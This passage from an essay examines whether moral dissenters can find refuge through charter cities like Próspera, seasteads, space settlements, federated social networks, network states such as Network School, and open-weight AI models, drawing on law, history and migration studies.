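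Someone whose government wanted to imprison them would first have to get into Honduras, since Próspera issues no passports, and then be able to afford to live in the zone. The company that runs it earns money from fees and property development, and its plans describe attracting investors, international firms and "top-talent". Like Frederick William when he turned away unskilled Huguenots, it has a reason to choose newcomers by what they can contribute. The law required 90 percent of the zone's workers to be Honduran, so the project was never only for rich foreigners. But a poor exile wanted by a powerful government would bring in little revenue and might cause a diplomatic dispute.

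The exile would not be safe from pursuit either. Honduras could extradite them, and the company Honduras Próspera complains that police forced their way onto its property in 2024. The company can seek compensation from an international tribunal, but an exile who lost their refuge when the zone closed could not, unless they had also invested in the zone.

Many of the people who object to Próspera on moral grounds live near it. Pineda accuses it of promoting projects at Satuyé, on the land of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, without consulting them. The company replies to such criticism by pointing to the jobs, running water and English classes it has provided in Crawfish Rock, a village beside the Roatán site. These benefits may well be real, but they don't give the villagers a say in Próspera's rules, which a notary's declaration could extend to neighboring land.

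### A cabin off Phuket

People who build at sea don't need land from a government. In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, lived in a small floating cabin off the Thai island of Phuket. They believed it was just outside Thailand's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. That April the Thai authorities accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence punishable by death. The couple fled before the navy boarded the cabin and towed it ashore.

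Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls the building and use of artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from its shore. A platform beyond that limit could fly a state's flag and accept that state's laws, or fly no flag and have no government to protest if a navy boarded it. Its residents would also need regular deliveries of food and fuel from a port, where officials could stop the boats.

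### Freedom cities

In 2023 Donald Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on US federal land. By March 2025 the Freedom Cities Coalition was promoting legislation for them, with help from Próspera's chief of staff. Its supporters wanted to let residents run drug trials, build nuclear reactors and put up buildings without waiting for approval from the usual federal agencies.

Americans already have the freedoms of speech and religion that earlier refugees crossed borders to find, so exemptions of this kind would mostly help people in dispute with regulators. A federal city could in principle shelter people from the surrounding state's moral laws, but Congress would have to legislate the exception, because federal law applies the state's criminal law on such land wherever Congress has made no rule of its own. Congress could also repeal the exception, and the city would offer no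 extra safety to someone in trouble with the federal government.

These projects all need permission from a state that can withdraw it. Their founders have mostly sought lighter regulation. A government may grant that in return for investment, but it has much less to gain from sheltering moral dissenters from other countries.

### Settlers under a flag

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the Moon, Mars or any other part of space as territory, but it still leaves settlers under government authority. A state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew, even on another planet. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. An American company's base on Mars would therefore be under American authority, much as a ship on the high seas is under the law of the country whose flag it flies.

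The treaty contains something like rendition. If astronauts make an emergency landing in another country, that country must promptly return them to the state that registered their craft. The drafters had rescue in mind, and it is unclear what would happen if an astronaut asked for asylum.

SpaceX's terms of service for Starlink, its internet business, describe Mars as "a free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. A contract between a company and its customers can't cancel the Outer Space Treaty, which is an agreement between states, although a state can leave the treaty with a year's notice. Supplies would probably matter more than either document. A young settlement would depend on Earth for medicine, electronics and spare parts, so a government that controlled the launch sites could enforce most of its demands without sending soldiers.

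### Control of the air

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell is more worried about rulers inside the settlement. On Mars, machines would have to make the air, and the people running them could threaten everyone's lives by cutting it off, which no ruler on Earth can do. They would also have a believable excuse for strict control, since one saboteur could kill everyone in the settlement. In *Interplanetary Liberty* (2022), Cockell argues that settlers should design settlements to prevent such tyranny from the beginning, for example by dividing oxygen production among many independent suppliers.

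A person uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, so a family of four in a space settlement would need roughly 100 kilograms to last a month if their supplier cut them off. They could probably store that much, but they would also need power, heat and water, and they would have nowhere to go when the month ended. Flights between Earth and Mars are practical only about every 26 months and take half a year or more. A persecuted settler might wait two years for a seat, and the settlement's rulers could refuse them one.

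Many cities on Earth also depend on a single water supply, and their rulers don't usually threaten to shut it off. Courts, elections and outside help restrain them, and space settlers could have at least the first two. The technicians who ran the air plant might also restrain a ruler by threatening to strike, unless AI replaced them. Cockell's argument therefore suggests that tyranny would be more dangerous in space than on Earth, but doesn't quite show that it would be more common.

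### Weapons and first claims

The political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes large-scale space settlement for the foreseeable future. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that settlements would grow apart from Earth and become its rivals, with terrible weapons available to both. People who learned to steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. A rock 100 metres across, moving at 20 kilometres a second, carries about as much energy as 60 megatons of TNT, more than the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Like Cockell, Deudney expects governments in space habitats to be oppressive.

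Diverting an asteroid toward Earth would take years, and astronomers might well notice in time. But fear of an attack could still limit settlers' freedom, because it would give governments on Earth a strong reason never to let a settlement out of their control. Bostrom applies the same logic to easily made weapons. Deudney's own solution would also close this exit, because it would require every country able to launch large rockets to agree to hold back and to keep that agreement for generations.

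In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make the lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns. The sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so whoever captured a large part of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. MacAskill also thinks it reasonably likely that first arrivals would keep what they seized, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". It is unclear which private uses of space resources the Outer Space Treaty allows.

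He suggests delaying large claims until there are rules for them. States could agree now on limits that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's, or they could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Such rules might keep one owner from taking every possible refuge for dissenters, but they would also give the states that made them a veto over who could leave.

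Goldstein and Salib are less alarmed by first claims. Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither man's company dominates world markets today. Early owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and owners who refuse to sell give others a reason to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up a company that grows too powerful, as the United States did with Rockefeller's Standard Oil.

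That example seems to support MacAskill at least as much, because it took a government stronger than Standard Oil to break it up. A company that had captured much of the sun's energy might have no government above it. Trade also wouldn't necessarily produce refuges. An owner might sell dissenters land on Mars but keep the power to make the laws there, as the company did with land in Próspera.

### Distance and founding rules

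Goldstein and Salib imagine a loose federation in which some planets are fairly isolated, and they hope that distance will protect variety. Distance between stars would limit what a ruler could do. The nearest star is 4.2 light years from the sun, so a governor there who asked Earth for instructions would wait more than eight years for an answer. An expedition sent to punish a rebellion there would take 42 years to arrive at a tenth of the speed of light. But an order from Earth reaches Mars within about 22 minutes.

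But an authority that expected to lose control could send its enforcers with the settlers. If loyal AI systems ran the ships and later the air supply, they could keep applying the original rules long after people on Earth stopped giving orders. Distance would then protect those rules from reformers on Earth and leave dissenters in the settlement without outside help.

Distance can also protect wrongs, as it did for the Boers who kept captured children as unpaid workers beyond the reach of British magistrates. Goldstein and Salib think that groups that isolate themselves to avoid unwelcome moral arguments will usually fall behind more open societies. Falling behind hurts them only if the open societies can compete with them, so a community with a star system to itself could fall far behind and still carry on for a very long time.

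Whether a settlement becomes a refuge depends partly on whether outsiders can coerce it and partly on whether its founders have already fixed the rules when dissenters arrive. The cost of space travel makes it more likely that founders will set the rules in advance. Roger Williams could leave Massachusetts and start Providence with a few followers, but founding a town on Mars would take the resources of a state or a very large company. That sponsor would probably choose the settlers and write the agreement they had to sign.

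A founder could leave room for later dissent. Pennsylvania's Quakers began with the wrong view of slavery, but their meetings let critics raise the question again each year. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". On Mars, such a limit would give a vote to people who had grown up there and never agreed to the original rules. The vote would have little effect if the founders still controlled the air supply and ignored the result.

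Those children might also be unable to leave. Mars has 38 percent of Earth's gravity, and nobody knows whether a person who grew up there could live on Earth.

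## Online communities as places to go

Joining an online community takes a few minutes and usually costs nothing, so people who cannot afford to emigrate can still do it. But they remain under the same government. In 2008 the Saudi writer Raif Badawi started an online forum where liberals could discuss religion and politics. The authorities arrested him in 2012, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison and 1,000 lashes. His wife, Ensaf Haidar, who had left the country with their children, settled in Canada and campaigned openly for him while he served his sentence.

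Anyone who speaks online is subject to at least two authorities. The company running the platform can delete their posts or close their account, and the state can send the police. Changing platforms lets a person escape the company's authority but not the state's.

In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban the video app TikTok, many Americans moved to the Chinese app RedNote, which censors political posts much more heavily. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (2025) found that activity fell after the first surge. An American who breaks RedNote's political rules may lose an account, but someone in China could go to prison for the same post.

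### Federated networks

On most platforms, one company makes the rules for everybody. A federated network consists of separate servers that set their own rules but can exchange posts, much as people with different email providers can write to each other. Mastodon, released in 2016, is the best-known example. Anyone can run a server, and each user opens an account on one. When a user follows somebody on another server, the user's server subscribes to that person's posts and displays them.

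A server can also refuse to exchange posts with another. In 2019 Gab, a platform popular with the far right, switched to Mastodon's software, and many servers blocked it. Gab's users could still talk to each other, but not to people on those servers.

Mastodon's servers are a lot like the communities in Kukathas's archipelago, except that they are much easier to leave. Users can move to another server and take their followers with them, although their old posts stay behind. *Flocking to Mastodon* (Zia, He and colleagues, 2023) studied 136,009 people who had joined Mastodon from Twitter and found that about 4 percent had already switched servers. They typically left big general servers for specialised ones, such as one for historians.

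The largest quarter of the servers held 96 percent of users, and Zia and his co-authors warn that a small number of administrators could end up in control. But that quarter is about 720 of the 2,879 servers, which still gave users far more choice than Twitter did.

Every server is also in some country. In May 2023, FBI agents searched the home of an administrator of Kolektiva, a Mastodon server popular with anarchists, in an unrelated investigation and took an unencrypted copy of the server's database. In 2025, Bluesky, a newer network that also lets outsiders build their own apps and servers, hid 72 accounts from users in Turkey at the Turkish government's request. People there could still see the accounts through some independent apps, so the network's open design weakened the censorship, but it gave account owners no protection from arrest.

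### Two communities that Reddit shut out

In November 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women for their loneliness. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. Both communities moved to websites of their own. Few people would call either a movement for moral reform, but their moves provide some of the best evidence on what an unpopular group loses by moving.

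For *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one straight line to daily activity before the move and another to daily activity after it, then measured the drop between them. They left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when activity was unusually erratic.

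| | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People who posted, after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Total posts, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Total posts, after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| Drop in daily posts at the move, as a share of the earlier average | 55% | 73% |

The last row makes the moves look more damaging than the totals do. The Incels forum had been growing fast, so its activity just before the ban was well above its earlier average, and many posts remained even after a large drop from that peak. Both communities lost most of their users but kept much of their conversation. They also attracted fewer newcomers, which matters more to a group that hopes to persuade others.

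Those who moved had been unusually active on Reddit. The researchers matched 8,651 members of The_Donald by username across the two sites. These members had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit, compared with 37 for all users there, and they typically posted about 40 percent less after the move. The most committed members left together, as Hirschman would have expected, but moving doesn't seem to have made them more active.

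The_Donald became more hostile after it moved to its new site. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as "leftists", the share that software rated as highly toxic rose from roughly 2 to 3 percent. Members also used words like "we" and "they" more often. The Incels forum showed no clear change in toxicity. The move may not have caused all of the change on The_Donald, because its first months on the new site coincided with the start of the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

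### Leaving Twitter, mostly in part

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Many users objected to his plans for it, and more than a million people registered on Mastodon within about two weeks. Zia and his co-authors found 136,009 users by searching tweets and profiles for Mastodon addresses, then tracked their posts on both platforms until the end of November.

Only 2.3 percent of the Twitter users who announced a Mastodon address had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts. The group as a whole tweeted about as much as before, and 9 percent had never posted on Mastodon. On average, only 6 percent of the accounts each person followed on Twitter had also moved. The typical user had 744 followers on Twitter after more than eleven years there, and 38 on Mastodon after about five weeks. The sample excludes people who left without announcing a new address, so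 it probably understates how many quit Twitter completely.

Later work also suggests that most people only partly left Twitter. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) calls the move to Mastodon "unfinished" and found that daily sign-ups tended to rise with the number of prominent tweets about Musk and Twitter. Mastodon fell from about 2.5 million monthly users in late 2022 to under a million by 2025. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) followed people who announced that they were leaving X and found that only about 20 percent stopped posting there. Because so few follow through, threats to leave put little pressure on a platform.

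Bluesky has done better, growing from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) found that most daily activity held steady, but that users followed new accounts much faster until early 2025, probably in part because of Brazil's temporary ban on X and departures from X after the American election in November 2024. Frustration with the Democratic Party was one of the largest political topics on Bluesky, and this seems to be a disagreement among people who mostly vote the same way.

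People who move to a new online community seem to need their old contacts there. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) found that only about 30 percent of the links among some 75,000 migrants reappeared on Mastodon. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) reported that academics who moved from X to Bluesky stayed active longer if they found more of their old contacts on the first day, although keen users would probably have found more contacts and stayed longer anyway.

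The same study found that academics mostly followed one another to Bluesky by "simple contagion", in which each contact who moves makes a person a little more likely to move, just as each sick colleague makes you more likely to catch a cold. In the village of ten objectors, people waited for a set number of others to join, so one person leaving could stop the whole protest. Moving to Bluesky is less fragile because nobody has to wait, and it is much less dangerous than protesting.

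### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, an American technology investor, wants online communities to become countries. In *The Network State* (2022) he proposed that people with a shared purpose first gather online, then learn to act together, and then buy land in many places, linked through the internet. Once a community was large and rich enough, an existing government might recognise it as a state.

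His plan starts from moral dissent. In the chapter *On Network States*, he writes that each community needs a "moral innovation", a principle that its members think is good and the rest of the world thinks is bad, or the reverse. His examples range from rejecting sugar to reviving a traditional religion. He points out that America's religious colonies survived hardships that made commercial ones fail, because their members had a reason to stay together.

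Members would sign a digital contract and deposit money or other assets. If they broke the rules, the community could freeze the deposit and lock them out of its buildings. Srinivasan leaves crimes such as assault to the surrounding country's police until the community wins recognition, which is the last stage. Until then, an aspiring network state can practise only what its host country allows. Its members could give up sugar almost anywhere, but they would remain under the host's criminal law even if they thought it unjust.

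The strongest criticism comes from Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter, in *We need network societies, not network states*. They call exit "a necessary right" but point out that people need somewhere to go. They also think Srinivasan's version is lopsided, because he insists on people's right to leave existing countries but gives the founder of the new one control over its members' property. Someone who would lose a $20,000 deposit by leaving might put up with nearly $20,000 worth of bad government first. They estimate that at most 1 percent of the world's people would both want to join a network state and be able to afford it.

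Srinivasan argues that anyone may leave to start a rival community, and that having many communities to choose from makes consent more real than it is in most countries. But someone has to enforce the right to leave. In Nozick's framework a central authority does this, and in an unrecognised network state the host country's courts can. If the community won full independence, its members would lose that protection unless they could reach a foreign court.

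Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, raises the problem of defence. Ukrainians risked their lives for their country, and it's hard to imagine many people doing the same for a community they had joined for its tax rules. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), which is more sympathetic to Srinivasan, argues that online communities may not need territory or recognition. Communities without them would be easier to found, but their members would give up the chance to live under different laws.

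### From Malaysia to Kazakhstan

No network state has won diplomatic recognition. The Financial Times has counted about 120 "startup societies", according to the wiki entry *Balaji Srinivasan*, but the term covers many kinds of project. Srinivasan's own prototype of a network state, Network School, opened in 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a mostly empty development in southern Malaysia. It began with 128 people and later had several hundred at a time, according to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty*. Accommodation started at about $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, which is more than most people in the world earn.

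In July 2026 an activist group accused the school of bringing in Israelis, whom Malaysia generally does not admit. In *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*, Ang (2026) reports that investigators found no violations involving travel documents. The city council revoked the school's business licence anyway, saying the school had broken its licensing conditions and misused the premises. Malaysia also ordered a resident with American and Israeli citizenship to leave. Three months earlier, the country's digital minister had praised the campus.

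Srinivasan signed an agreement with Kazakhstan the day after the council's decision. By November the school had a branch in Astana, which President Tokayev welcomed (Kemelova, 2026, *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch*). The quick move shows that an online community can survive losing its site, because its members can regroup elsewhere. But Kazakhstan wanted technology companies and skilled workers. In 2023 one of its courts had sentenced Marat Zhylanbayev, the leader of an unregistered opposition party, to seven years in prison. Like the chartered zones, the school depends on a host government that can change its mind and may not tolerate its own dissenters.

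Some experiments don't need a new state. In *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, Buterin puts Culdesac, a car-free neighbourhood on the outskirts of Phoenix, at the more ordinary end of the same movement. Arizona doesn't require anyone to own a car, so people who object to cars can show at Culdesac that a neighbourhood works without them.

### AI models anyone can download

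A few companies make the most capable AI models and decide what those models will help with. Someone whose moral views differ from a company's may find that its model refuses a request or keeps steering them towards the usual opinion. They can avoid this by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and retrain it. The developer can't read what users write to their own copies or take those copies back.

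In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Minorities can also adapt open technology to their own needs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

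Open models trail closed ones by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open models on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

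The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests some time after January 2025 and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. A few months hardly matter for writing or translating a pamphlet, but they could matter a great deal to someone defending a phone against spyware that a government built with the best models.

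Hardware is a bigger obstacle for most people. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 550 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. A dissenter can run a much smaller model at home, or rent servers from another company and accept its rules.

Governments can still forbid open models that companies have released. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A ban could not erase the copies people already had, but governments could punish people for keeping them, as Spain did with forbidden books. Open models let people escape bad rules but also good ones, such as safeguards against helping with weapons.

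### Allies within reach

Online communities are best at bringing together people who would never otherwise meet. Suppose one person in 10,000 rejects a practice that everyone else accepts. A town of 20,000 would have two such people, who may never find each other. Among the roughly six billion people online, there would be 600,000. Language and censorship divide them, but even one in a hundred would be enough for a busy forum. Its members can work out their arguments and learn how many others agree, which may give some of them the courage to speak up where they live.

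Dissenters can also publish abroad without leaving home. Jacob Böhme never moved to Amsterdam, but printers there published most of his books after his death. A blogger in Riyadh can publish a post on a foreign server the day it is written. This works best when someone in the community has left the country. Teacher Li can publish protest footage from China because he lives abroad, but the people who send it to him risk arrest if the police identify them. A false name gives them some protection, as it gave Castellio, but spyware or an informer can still expose them.

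An online community can try out new rules for itself, and Mastodon has shown that a social network can work without a single owner. Testing a different law this way is much harder. People who want to abolish prisons can collect every argument and study on the subject in one forum, but they cannot close a prison and see what happens to crime nearby. They need power in some jurisdiction to do that, and their 600,000 supporters may not be a majority in any.
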